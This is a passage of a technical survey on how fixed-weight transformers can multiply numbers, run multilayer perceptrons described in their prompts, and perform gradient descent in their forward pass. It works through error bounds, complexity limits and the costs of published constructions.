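A later layer can subtract ½ and multiply by 4, which leaves an error of about (xy)³/12 for small products. For 0.1 × 0.1, the error is less than a thousandth of the GeLU gadget's. For 1 × 1, this method gives 0.92, while the GeLU gadget gives 0.34. The score can also be a dot product w·x, so one head can replace a row of multiplications. But each result needs its own head, as with the SiLU neurons. Some theoretical work avoids this problem by leaving out softmax, so the products reach the output directly.

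Yan and colleagues keep softmax in the attention layers and use a ReLU layer to multiply two numbers in the same token. Their transformer predicts a new output by comparing the new input with the examples in the prompt. The similarity measure is an exponential, so the construction can use the exponential in softmax instead of having to undo it.

### Bounded inputs and growing errors

Every ReLU gadget becomes inaccurate outside the range it was designed for. Beyond the last breakpoint, the approximation of x² continues as a straight line. For example, the four-piece version on the interval from −2 to 2 gives 28 for 10². Adding units can widen the accurate range but can't make it unlimited, because a finite ReLU network eventually becomes linear along any line, while x² keeps curving. Whoever sets the weights must therefore know in advance how large every number can get, including the intermediate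 results. Yan and colleagues assume bounds on the data in the prompt, then prove that the coefficients their transformer computes stay bounded at every step.

Errors also pass from one multiplication to the next. Suppose the gadget has error δ, and its inputs x̃ and ỹ differ from the correct x and y by at most ε₁ and ε₂. Because x̃ỹ − xy = x̃(ỹ − y) + y(x̃ − x), the error of the result is at most

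δ + |x̃|ε₂ + |y|ε₁

If all the numbers lie between −1 and 1, the error in a product is at most the sum of the errors in its two factors, plus a new error of up to δ. Computing x⁸ by squaring three times therefore gives errors of at most δ, 3δ and 7δ. Kong and colleagues prove a looser general bound of d²δ for the power xᵈ, and clip each intermediate result to keep it between −1 and 1. Without such limits errors can grow much faster, since squaring a number as large as 10 can multiply its old error by 20.

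The same calculation applies to an emulated network. Suppose each unit has 100 inputs, and the absolute values of its weights sum to 2. One layer then turns an error of ε into at most 100δ + 2ε, and ReLU never makes an error larger. After ten layers the total can reach 100δ(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512), or about 100,000δ. Keeping the final error to 0.01 therefore requires products accurate to about one in ten million. Compared with the earlier target of one in a million, this takes about three times as many units in the single-layer method, or two more layers of folding.

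Errors can stay bounded over many steps, however. In the method that Yan and colleagues implement, each step multiplies the existing error by a factor ρ below 1 before adding a new error of at most B, so the accumulated new errors never exceed B/(1 − ρ), which is 10B for ρ = 0.9, no matter how many steps the transformer takes. The gadgets still have to become more accurate as the prompt gets longer, because the prediction combines results from all N examples. To keep the prediction's error around ε, the construction makes each product accurate to about ε/N, so the feed-forward width grows like √(N/ε).

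## Running a multilayer perceptron whose weights are given in the context

To run an MLP described in its prompt, a transformer must multiply the MLP's weights by its hidden values. Attention scores contain such products, but softmax distorts them before they reach the output. The simplest fix is to replace softmax with ReLU.

### One token per hidden unit

Wang, Jiang and Li (2024), in *In-context Learning on Function Classes Unveiled for Transformers*, define attention with a general activation function in place of softmax. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* uses ReLU, so that one head updates token i by

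hᵢ ← hᵢ + Σⱼ r(qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ

The weights r(qᵢ · kⱼ) need not sum to 1, and a token with a negative score contributes nothing. (Wang and colleagues also divide the sum by the number of tokens, which larger value matrices can undo if all prompts have the same length.)

Now give each hidden unit of the emulated network its own token. The token for unit k holds the unit's weight vector wₖ, its bias bₖ and an address eₖ, which is a vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The query token holds the input x, the number 1 and a row of empty slots. Let the query matrix copy (x, 1), the key matrix copy (wₖ, bₖ) and the value matrix copy eₖ. The query token then receives

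Σₖ r(wₖ · x + bₖ) eₖ

which puts the output of unit k into slot k. The three matrices only copy coordinates, so they are the same for every MLP of this shape.

The next attention layer uses the filled slots as its query. The tokens for the MLP's second layer have addresses in a new group of slots, and the value matrix copies only that group, so all other tokens contribute zero regardless of their scores. L attention layers therefore compute L layers of ReLU units exactly, for inputs of any size. The weight tokens also attend to one another, which writes meaningless numbers into their own slots. These numbers don't affect the result, because each attention layer takes its keys from the unchanged weights and its values from slots that no earlier layer has written to.

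If the last layer has no ReLU, we can again use the identity z = r(z) − r(−z) to represent each output with two tokens. One token holds the output weights and a positive address, and the other holds the same weights and address with their signs reversed.

### The XOR network as a prompt

The XOR network from the earlier sections has two inputs and two hidden units, and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. The prompt encodes the network in four tokens, followed by the query. The input here is (2, 1), which gives a negative output, so both output tokens matter, although it isn't a pair of bits.

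| Token | Weights and bias (or input and 1) | Hidden slots | Output slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 1, 1, −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Output, positive part | 1, −2, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Output, negative part | −1, 2, 0 | 0, 0 | −1 |
| Query | 2, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In the first attention layer, the query token's scores with the two hidden units are 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 and 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so its hidden slots become (3, 2). Its score with itself is 6, but its own slots are still empty, so this adds nothing. In the second attention layer, the query is (3, 2, 1). The positive output token scores 3 − 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The negative output token scores −3 + 4 = 1 and writes the correct answer, 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, into the output slot.

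If the two output tokens hold (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) instead, the same transformer computes AND.

A network with one hidden layer needs only a single attention layer. The token for unit k holds its output weight uₖ instead of an address, so the query token receives Σₖ uₖ r(wₖ · x + bₖ), which here is 1 × 3 − 2 × 2 = −1. ReLU attention over weight tokens is therefore a feed-forward layer, h + W₂r(W₁h), whose weights come from the prompt, with the keys as the rows of W₁ and the values as the columns of W₂.

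### What softmax changes

Softmax weights sum to 1 and depend only on the differences between scores, so the hidden values are lost. Two hidden units with scores 3 and 2 would put 0.73 and 0.27 into the slots, and so would two units with scores 1 and 0.

One remedy is to multiply all scores by a small number ε, since exp(εs) is close to 1 + εs. Each weight token also gets a twin with its weights, bias and address negated. If sₖ is the score of unit k before the scaling, slot k receives

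(exp(εsₖ) − exp(−εsₖ)) / Z ≈ 2εsₖ / T

Here Z is the sum of all the exponentials, each close to 1, so Z is close to the number of tokens T. The feed-forward layer of the same block can then multiply by T/(2ε) and apply ReLU. For the earlier scores of 3 and 2, with ε = 0.01 and five tokens (two pairs of twins and a query token whose own score is 0), this method recovers 2.9997 and 1.9996. A softmax transformer thus still needs only one block per MLP layer, but the result is approximate, and T has to be known in advance. Rounding also limits how small ε can be, as it limited the GeLU gadget.

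Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, instead make the attention scores large, so that softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token. They lay a grid over the range of possible dot products, and the heads together return the grid point nearest to the true value. They prove that two layers of softmax attention can in this way reproduce, as closely as desired, any attention head whose matrices appear in the prompt. They note that the method also covers a linear map θx with θ in the prompt. To run an MLP, the transformer then only needs to apply a ReLU between such maps, and its feed-forward layers can do that.

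The method needs many heads. If the dot products lie between −10 and 10, the prompt has 102 tokens and each dot product must be accurate to 0.01, the formula from Hu and colleagues gives 40 heads for every row of every matrix. Emulating one head with 64 rows in each of its three matrices then takes 7,680 heads. They acknowledge that such choices are non-standard and expect fewer heads to be enough in practice. When they trained small models to emulate an attention head, the mean squared error fell from 3.47 with one head to 0.69 with twelve, which is still far from the arbitrary precision of the theorem.

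### Where to keep the weights

An MLP with W inputs and L layers of W units has LW² weights, excluding biases. The token-per-unit layout spreads them over LW tokens. Each token needs W coordinates for weights (or for the input) and LW coordinates for the slots.

The alternative is to store all the weights in every token. In Wang and colleagues' construction, each token contains one example and a full copy of the emulated network's weights. Hu and colleagues put two copies in each token, one of them multiplied by the token's position. For the attention head above, with 64-dimensional inputs, this comes to 24,742 coordinates per token.

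*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* uses a third layout. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

A = ũ₁u₁ᵀ + ũ₂u₂ᵀ + … + ũᵣuᵣᵀ

and gives each piece two tokens, one for u and one for ũ. To compute Az, the transformer takes the dot product of each u with z, multiplies the matching ũ by the result and adds everything up. A matrix of full rank needs 2W tokens, but a matrix of rank 5 needs only ten, however large it is.

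| Layout | Tokens for the weights | Coordinates per token | For L = 3 and W = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per unit | LW | (L + 1)W | 300 tokens of 400 |
| Two tokens per rank-one piece, full rank | 2LW | 4W + 8 | 600 tokens of 408 |
| All weights in every token | None besides the examples | More than LW² | Every token over 30,000 |

A width of 30,000 would be at or above the top of the range that Elhage and colleagues gave for large models, even though the emulated network here is tiny. Giving each token its own copy of the weights puts everything the token needs in one place, which is convenient for a transformer that has to change the weights as well as use them. A transformer that only runs the network doesn't need the copies, since any token can attend to a single shared set.

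### Reusing the same layers

The token-per-unit construction needs one attention layer for each layer of the MLP. A transformer can run deeper networks by applying the same blocks repeatedly, an idea theorists first used to build general-purpose computers. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput et al., 2023) describes a transformer that takes its own output as its next input. The input contains a list of instructions, a memory and a scratchpad for the current step. On each pass, the transformer copies one instruction and its data to the scratchpad, carries out the instruction, writes the result to memory and moves to the next instruction or jumps to another.

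The copying uses softmax attention as a lookup. Each position's code is its number in binary, written with 1s and −1s. With eight positions, a code's dot product with itself is 3, and its dot product with any other code is at most 1. Multiplying these scores by a large factor before the softmax therefore puts almost all the weight on the position given in the instruction. However, the scratchpad token holds the same code as a pointer, so it attends equally to itself and to that position. It receives the average of its old content and the new data, and the feed-forward layer doubles this average and subtracts the old content to recover the new data.

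Nine layers are enough for a computer with a single instruction: subtract one number from another, and jump if the result is zero or negative. In principle, this instruction suffices for any program. The numbers in this machine are strings of bits, so one of the nine layers can round away the small errors that softmax introduces. Giannou and colleagues then allow instructions of the form

mem[c] = f(mem[a], mem[b])

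where f can be any of a fixed set of functions, such as matrix multiplication. To run an MLP, the program multiplies a weight matrix by the current hidden vector, applies the activation function and repeats. A deeper MLP takes more passes but no more layers. Unlike bits, however, an MLP's hidden values can be any real numbers, so there are no fixed values to round them to.

*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* replaces the loop with text generation. Its seven-layer transformer computes one layer of the MLP each time it generates a token, and the new token holds the hidden vector for the next step. The same seven layers can run an MLP of any depth, and the token width doesn't grow with depth because the hidden values need no slots. The result is exact according to the theorem, but the position codes must include a number of at least dTB⁴ᴸ, where d is the width of the MLP, T is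 the number of prompt tokens and B bounds the length of the vectors u and ũ. For ten full-rank layers of 100 units and B = 2, this is about 2 × 10¹⁷. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so adding a typical hidden value to a number that large would lose the hidden value.

### Programming a random transformer

All these constructions use carefully chosen fixed weights for the transformer. Two papers from 2026 show that random weights can be enough, although in neither paper does the transformer run an MLP layer by layer.

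*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) proves that a fixed attention-only transformer can simulate every attention-only transformer of a given size. A randomly initialised one also works with probability 1. The target transformer is described in the embedding matrix rather than in the prompt. This matrix turns each input token into the vector that enters the first layer. Because there are no feed-forward layers, a token's content is only multiplied by matrices as it passes from head to head, so the embedding can contain precomputed products of the target's matrices for every possible route. The fixed layers only have to select the right products.

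The number of routes can make the universal transformer very wide. With one head per layer, the required width grows in proportion to the number of layers L, but with H heads it grows like Hᴸ. For a target with six layers, 512 coordinates per token and 64 dimensions per head, the universal transformer needs 3,584 coordinates with one head per layer and about 173 million with eight. Liu and colleagues prove that exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that reproduces the target's attention patterns. The method would also fail for an MLP, because two matrices with a ReLU between them can't be multiplied in advance.

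In Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, the description is back in the prompt. They use a soft prompt, which consists of arbitrary vectors that need not correspond to words, and a single layer of softmax attention with random weights. Their method imitates kernel regression, which predicts f(x) as a weighted average of known values yᵢ at points xᵢ, with weights proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²). The number h sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance. Expanding the exponent gives

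−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h² = x · xᵢ/h² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2h² − ‖x‖²/2h²

The last term is the same for every i, so softmax cancels it. The rest is a linear function of x plus a constant, which is also the form of an attention score. Hsu and Lai can therefore solve a system of linear equations for each prompt vector so that its score matches the exponent and its value is yᵢ. They also add a constant to these scores to make the query token's attention to itself negligible. If the weights are random, the equations are solvable with probability 1.

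This works for any function that doesn't change too abruptly, which includes every ReLU MLP on a bounded set of inputs. But the transformer never computes the MLP's hidden units, and the accuracy depends heavily on the number of input dimensions. For functions with a bounded slope and ten-dimensional inputs, the error bound shrinks like n^(−1/6) for a prompt of n vectors, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many vectors.

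### Why fixed depth is not enough for every network

A transformer with L blocks can run an MLP with L layers, and it can run deeper MLPs by looping its blocks or generating tokens. Complexity theory suggests that one pass through a fixed number of blocks can't run MLPs of every depth.

The argument uses a class of problems called TC⁰. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of these gates can solve it with a depth that stays fixed as the input length n grows and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with n. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it stores each number with about log n bits. An attention layer mainly adds up n numbers, which threshold circuits can do at constant depth, so each transformer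 layer becomes a fixed number of circuit levels.

Running an MLP of arbitrary depth is probably harder than that. The following units act as logic gates on bits:

- AND: r(x + y − 1)
- NOT: r(1 − x)
- copy: r(x)

An MLP can compute any Boolean circuit, using one layer per level of the circuit. A transformer that could run any MLP described in its prompt could therefore find the output of any circuit described there. This task, the circuit value problem, is complete for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, which means that simple translations turn every problem in P into a case of it. If a transformer of fixed depth could solve it, everything in P would be in TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question, though researchers generally believe that P is much larger.

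For circuits of limited depth, Merrill and Sabharwal give a construction much like the token-per-unit one. Their transformer has 2d layers and evaluates any threshold circuit of depth d that is written in its input. For each level of the circuit, one layer fetches the inputs to every gate, and another counts how many of each gate's inputs are 1 and compares the count with that gate's threshold.

These limits don't apply to a transformer that takes its own output as input. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that log-precision transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if they use hard attention that averages over ties and generate polynomially many tokens before answering. They also report that log-precision transformers stay within TC⁰ if they generate only about log n tokens. The tokens in these results come from a finite vocabulary, whereas in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*,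 one generated token is a vector that holds an entire hidden layer. A language model would have to write the same layer out in digits, which could take hundreds of tokens for 100 units.

The TC⁰ argument also concerns inputs of growing length, so it doesn't prevent a transformer with 100 blocks from running every 100-layer MLP that fits in its context.

### A limit that needs no conjecture

The conclusion about MLPs of unbounded depth rests on the unproven belief that TC⁰ and P differ. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) prove a limit without any such assumption, for transformers in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In their task, the prompt gives L functions as lookup tables, followed by a query. The transformer has to apply the first function, pass the result to the second along with another part of the query, and so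 on. Looking up an entry in a table is equivalent to multiplying a matrix of zeros and ones by a vector with a single 1, so the task is close to running an L-layer network described in the prompt.

The prompt lists the tables in reverse, with the one needed last at the beginning. Its tokens can't attend to anything later, so they can't find out which entry will matter. Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer with L layers fails at the task if

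Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of heads, d their dimension, p the number of bits per number and n the length of the prompt. With L + 1 layers, a transformer whose size grows only like a power of log n succeeds. So does a one-layer transformer that generates intermediate tokens.

The token-per-unit construction also runs an L-layer MLP with L transformer layers, but it doesn't contradict this theorem. Its tokens must be at least as wide as the MLP, so their width grows in proportion to the number of weight tokens, which is far above the bound. The theorem rules out only transformers that are very small compared with their prompts, and it rules out nothing at realistic sizes. With two layers and a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06. Ruling out even Hdp = 1,000 would take a prompt of 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens. The theorem matters because it shows that a single extra layer can make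 an exponential difference to the size a transformer needs.

### Being told a function and working it out

A fixed transformer can run any MLP that its depth and width allow, given a suitable prompt. But somebody has to supply the MLP's weights, which means 30,000 correct numbers for three layers of 100 units.

*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* distinguishes between describing a function and giving examples of it, but its experiments use examples to test a theory about descriptions. They compare long and short worked examples in prompts for language models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 scored 82.5% with long examples and 78% with short ones. The paper presents this as support for its theory, in which a longer prompt can describe a larger network. But longer examples could help for many other reasons, and none of these prompts contained a network's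 weights.

The prompts of Hsu and Lai are closer to in-context learning because they encode example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). But writing such a prompt requires knowing the transformer's weights and solving equations with them, which ordinary users don't do. Hsu and Lai note that in-context learning fixes the form of the prompt and requires weights that can process it, whereas they fix the weights and look for a suitable prompt.

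Giannou and colleagues suggest that models such as GPT-3 might use similar internal subroutines, but add that their way of designing weights "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained".

The token-per-unit construction would work just as well if earlier blocks of the same transformer supplied the weights, but those blocks would have to compute the weights from the examples.

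## Training a multilayer perceptron inside the forward pass by gradient descent

The usual way to compute a network's weights w from examples is gradient descent on a loss L(w), which measures how wrong the predictions are. One step is

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The gradient ∇L lists how quickly the loss changes with each weight, and the learning rate η scales each gradient descent step. A transformer that trains an emulated network during its forward pass has to compute this gradient with its own layers, once per step.

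### One step for a linear model

For the linear model f(x) = w · x, a single attention layer can take a step. The squared-error loss over N examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one step changes the weights by

Δw = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ) xᵢ

If w starts at zero, the prediction for a query x after the step is

Δw · x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

This is attention without softmax, with x as the query, the xᵢ as keys and the (η/N)yᵢ as values. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) uses this match to prove that one head of this "linear" attention can perform the step exactly. The head needs no multiplication gadget and replaces all nine operations in the construction by Akyürek and colleagues.

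To take further steps, one might expect the transformer to store w. Von Oswald and colleagues change the targets instead. After the step, the error on example i is

(w + Δw) · xᵢ − yᵢ = w · xᵢ − (yᵢ − Δw · xᵢ)

so adding Δw to the weights has the same effect on the errors as subtracting Δw · xᵢ from each target. Every token holds a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the layer does this subtraction in all tokens at once. The next layer then fits what is left of the targets, again starting from zero weights. The query token has 0 in place of y, so it accumulates minus the prediction, and a change of sign at the end gives the answer.

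Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit y = 2x, with the query x = 3 and η = 0.2. The first layer computes Δw = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.

| Layers | Remaining targets | Sum of the steps Δw | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The prediction approaches 6, although no token ever holds the weight. The query token must not act as a key. After the first layer it holds −3, which isn't a target to fit, and using it as one in the second layer would make the prediction 1.8 instead of 4.5. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore exclude the query token from the keys and values. A single layer doesn't need this exclusion, since the query token still holds 0.

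*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) extends the result to any starting weights. It shows that the output of an L-layer linear transformer matches L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by a matrix so different directions can have different step sizes.

Attention can sometimes perform gradient descent even with softmax. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that L layers of ordinary softmax attention can exactly perform L steps of normalized gradient descent, which rescales each gradient, for logistic regression. In logistic regression, a linear model predicts which of two classes an input belongs to.

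### Keeping the weights in the residual stream

Changing the targets works only because a linear model's prediction is linear in its weights. When an MLP's hidden weights change, the effect on the prediction depends on all the other weights, so computing the next step requires the weights themselves.

One compromise is to train only the output layer. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that a feed-forward layer with fixed weights can turn each xᵢ into the hidden values of a network, and that linear attention can then fit output weights to those values. But the hidden layer's weights are the same for every prompt.

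*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a construction that uses ReLU attention and stores a copy of the model's weights w in every token. For a linear model with squared loss, the query contains w and the key contains (xⱼ, yⱼ), so their dot product can equal the prediction error w · xⱼ − yⱼ. ReLU removes negative scores, but two heads with opposite signs recover the full error because z = r(z) − r(−z), where r is the ReLU function. Multiplying each error by a value proportional to −xⱼ and summing over the examples gives a gradient step on w. For other losses, more heads approximate the loss's derivative by a sum of ReLUs.

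Each gradient descent step takes one transformer layer. If the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, the errors add up slowly. After L steps with errors of order ε each, the weights are within order Lε of those exact gradient descent would produce.

Bai and colleagues also bound the depth for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It needs at most three heads per layer and

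2κ ln(B/2ε) + 1

layers, with the first term rounded up. Here κ measures how unevenly the examples cover the input directions, and B is the product of the bounds on the inputs and the weights. For κ = 10, B = 10 and a prediction error of 0.01, this comes to 126 layers.

For linear regression, they also prove that the predictions are good on new data. With d input dimensions and noise of variance σ², the expected squared error exceeds that of the best linear model by only about dσ²/N, up to logarithmic factors. Their results therefore show both that the transformer can simulate the algorithm and that it predicts well, which none of the results for MLPs below do.

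All these constructions put xᵢ and yᵢ in the same token, whereas an ordinary prompt lists them one after the other. This matters little, because *Transformers as Statisticians* gives a two-layer transformer that copies each x into the token of its y, even when tokens can't attend to later ones. If z is the difference between two tokens' pair numbers, three ReLU heads compute

r(z + 1) − 2r(z) + r(z − 1)

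which is 1 for z = 0 and 0 for every other whole number, so each token copies only from its own pair.

### The gradient of a two-layer network

In this literature, a two-layer network has one hidden layer. Without biases, it computes

f(x) = Σₖ uₖ r(vₖ · x)

Let dᵢ be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the prediction, which is f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for squared error. With r′ for the slope of r, the gradient is

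∂L/∂uₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ r(vₖ · xᵢ)

∂L/∂vₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ uₖ r′(vₖ · xᵢ) xᵢ

Wang and colleagues, building on work by Bai and colleagues, divide one gradient descent step among the four sublayers of two transformer layers. The right-hand column below shows this step for a network with a single hidden unit and u = v = 1. The network trains on one example, (2, 5), with η = 0.1 and weights restricted to between −1.5 and 1.5.

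| Sublayer | What it computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First attention | The prediction f(xᵢ) | 1 × r(1 × 2) = 2 |
| First feed-forward | The loss derivative dᵢ | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Second attention | The average gradient and the new weights | u = 1 + 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 1.6, and v = 1.6 |
| Second feed-forward | The projection back into the allowed range | u = v = 1.5 |

The new prediction is 1.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 4.5, much closer to 5 than the original 2.

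In the first attention layer, xᵢ is the query, the vₖ are keys and the uₖ are values. Every token holds the same weights, so averaging over tokens changes nothing. The first feed-forward layer processes each token separately, and a marker makes it write 0 for the query token, whose y is unknown.

The second attention layer is the only sublayer that combines different examples. Each attention score is a dot product, so it can be a weighted sum of uₖdⱼ and vₖ · xⱼ. Several ReLU heads together can therefore approximate uₖdⱼ r′(vₖ · xⱼ), and with xⱼ as the value, their output approximates the gradient for vₖ.

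The projection keeps the weights within the range where the sums of ReLUs are accurate. To keep a weight between −B and B, the last feed-forward layer can use two hidden units:

w ← w − r(w − B) + r(−w − B)

After the final step, the transformer still has to run the trained network on the query, which takes one more attention layer.

### Deeper networks

Wang and colleagues extend the method to n-layer networks by recursion. They treat each unit in the last hidden layer as the output of a smaller network, compute that network's gradient first, and combine the results with the chain rule. Each additional layer of the MLP adds a number of transformer layers proportional to n, so a single gradient step takes on the order of n² layers. If K is the width of the MLP and ε the permitted error in the gradient, each layer needs on the order of nK²/ε² heads. (As printed, the proof does one multiplication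 with an attention layer that would average the gradients of different examples. A feed-forward layer, which works within one token, could do this multiplication without changing the order of growth.)

Wu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models*, save layers by using backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in deep networks. It starts at the output and works backwards, reusing each result. Let pⱼ be the output of layer j, Vⱼ its weight matrix, and sⱼ the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's values before the activation function. Then

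sⱼ = r′(Vⱼpⱼ₋₁) ⊙ (Vⱼ₊₁ᵀ sⱼ₊₁)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gradient for Vⱼ is the average of sⱼpⱼ₋₁ᵀ over the examples. For an N-layer network, each step takes 2N + 4 layers:

- N attention layers compute the outputs p₁, …, p_N.
- One attention layer computes all the slopes r′.
- One feed-forward layer computes the derivative of the loss.
- N multiplication layers compute s_N, …, s₁.
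- One attention layer updates the weights, and one feed-forward layer projects them.

Training an N-layer network for L steps of gradient descent takes (2N + 4)L transformer layers. For a ten-layer network, this is 24 transformer layers per step, whereas N² would be 100. Even so, training a three-layer network for 100 steps takes 1,000 transformer layers.

| Construction | Emulated network | Layers per step | Heads per layer (order of growth) |
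|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Two layers | 2 | ε⁻² log(1/ε) |
| Wang and colleagues | n layers | Order n² | nK²ε⁻² |
| Wu and colleagues, ReLU attention | N layers | 2N + 4 | ε⁻², with factors that depend on N and K left out |
| Wu and colleagues, softmax attention | N layers | 4 | One, but with no stated width |

The head counts aren't directly comparable, because only Wang and colleagues show how theirs depends on the size of the emulated network. They also present the missing logarithm as an improvement on Bai and colleagues, but their proof needs a bound on the largest error, and the approximation lemma they use bounds only the average error.

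The N multiplication layers, which multiply numbers within each token's vector without using other tokens, aren't part of a standard transformer. Wu and colleagues say that ordinary layers can't do this without further assumptions. That is true of exact products, but the ReLU multiplication gadgets above can approximate them. Two ordinary layers could replace each multiplication layer, one to form Vⱼ₊₁ᵀsⱼ₊₁ and one to multiply the result by the slopes.

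### What the simulation costs

Because every token holds all the weights, token width grows like NK². Wu and colleagues call this "very large" and hope that a cleverer construction can reduce it. They also compare operation counts per example and step, which are on the order of NK² for training the network directly and N³K⁵/ε² for the transformer. For three layers of 100 units and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the transformer needs about 900 million times as many operations.

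Much of this comes from using a general theorem about approximating smooth functions with ReLUs, which requires more ReLUs than any particular activation function needs. Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. They divide the range from −10 to 10 into 20 pieces and estimate that 80 ReLUs give an error of 0.625, more than half the sigmoid's range. A connected chain of 20 straight segments, like the one for x² above, needs only about 20 ReLUs and has an error of at most 0.012. As the error ε shrinks, the number of segments grows like 1/√ε rather than 1/ε². The same approach reduces the number of ReLUs needed for the sigmoid's slope, and the derivative of squared error needs no approximation.

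### Softmax attention and the lookup table

With softmax attention, Wu and colleagues need only four layers per gradient descent step, however deep the emulated network is. This may be less of an improvement over the ReLU version than it seems, because the proof relies on a universal approximation theorem instead of constructing the gradient computation. The theorem states that a large enough transformer can approximate any function of a certain kind. The proof covers gradient descent only because the map from (examples, w) to (examples, w − η∇L(w)) is such a function.

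The theorem doesn't specify a width, but its proof shows how large the transformer would be. A first feed-forward layer rounds every number in the input to one of G levels. An attention layer then gives each token an identifier that depends on the whole rounded input. A second feed-forward layer maps each identifier to the right output, using a lookup table much like Grosse's network for functions of D bits.

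A network with two inputs, five hidden units and one output has 15 weights. Each token holds 20 numbers, so a prompt with ten examples and a query holds 220. With ten levels per number, the table covers 10²²⁰ rounded inputs. Many of these never occur, because the weights are the same in every token and some entries are constant. Counting each weight and each data value only once leaves 10⁴⁷, and a ReLU layer generally needs about one hidden unit for each unrelated value it stores. Ten levels is also very coarse. Even if the output changes no faster than the input and all numbers lie between 0 and 1, the proof's error bound requires nearly 1,500 levels per number to reach an error of 0.01.

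A table of this kind does not require gradient descent. It could perform all L steps at once in the same four layers, since the combined map is also a function of the examples and the starting weights. Wu and colleagues remark that the theorem could equally provide a transformer that outputs the best weights directly, and they list the lack of explicit softmax weights as a limitation.

### A transformer that trains a transformer

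The emulated network can also be a transformer instead of an MLP. Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2024) propose Transformer in Transformer (TINT), in which a transformer runs and fine-tunes a smaller transformer during its forward pass. According to Wu and colleagues, TINT makes several changes to the standard architecture and uses linear attention. It also simplifies the gradient by ignoring the effect of the smaller transformer's attention scores, updating only the value weights in its attention layers, and approximating derivatives with Taylor expansions.

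Wu and colleagues regard their construction as more rigorous than TINT because it computes gradients for all the weights and bounds the error over many steps, while TINT's analysis bounds the error of each part in a single step. But the projects have different goals, since TINT simplifies the gradient to train a more complex network than the one Wu and colleagues train with the full gradient.

### How small errors grow

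An MLP's loss isn't convex, so the slow growth of errors that Bai and colleagues proved for linear models no longer holds. Two training runs that start almost together can drift apart and end at quite different weights. For two-layer networks, Bai and colleagues find that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and Wu and colleagues get the same result for N layers. Their bound on the distance from exact gradient descent after l steps is

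(1 + ηM)ˡ ε / M

where M limits how quickly the gradient can change. For M = 1, η = 0.1 and 100 steps, this is about 13,800ε. For a convex loss, it would be only 10ε.

To keep the final weights within 0.01 of the exact result, each gradient must be accurate to about 7 × 10⁻⁷. Ignoring constant factors, the ε⁻² formula gives about two trillion heads per layer. Approximating the sigmoid with a chain of segments would take a few thousand heads per hidden unit, so the exponential growth of the error doesn't by itself make the construction absurdly large.

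The bound is also a worst case. If training converges to a stable minimum, later steps can shrink earlier errors. Even if the weights drift from the exact path, the resulting network may still predict just as well.

### Strong convexity and swapped hidden units

Wang and colleagues bound the distance from exact gradient descent and also the distance from the true weights. For the second bound, they assume that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount m in every direction and so has only one minimum.

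The loss of an MLP generally has many, because the order of the hidden units makes no difference. The XOR network computes r(x₁ + x₂) − 2r(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Exchanging its two hidden units, along with their output weights, gives a different list of weights but the same function, so both lists have zero loss. With a strongly convex loss, the list halfway between them would have to do better still. Halfway, both units have bias −½ and output weight −½, and the network computes

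−r(x₁ + x₂ − ½)

For the input (1, 0) this is −½ instead of 1, and for (1, 1) it is −1.5 instead of 0.

Restricting the weights to a small region around a single minimum would require the transformer to start there, and it still fails for ReLU networks. Multiplying a hidden unit's input weights and bias by any positive factor and dividing its output weight by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. Each minimum therefore lies on a continuous curve of minima, along which the loss is flat.

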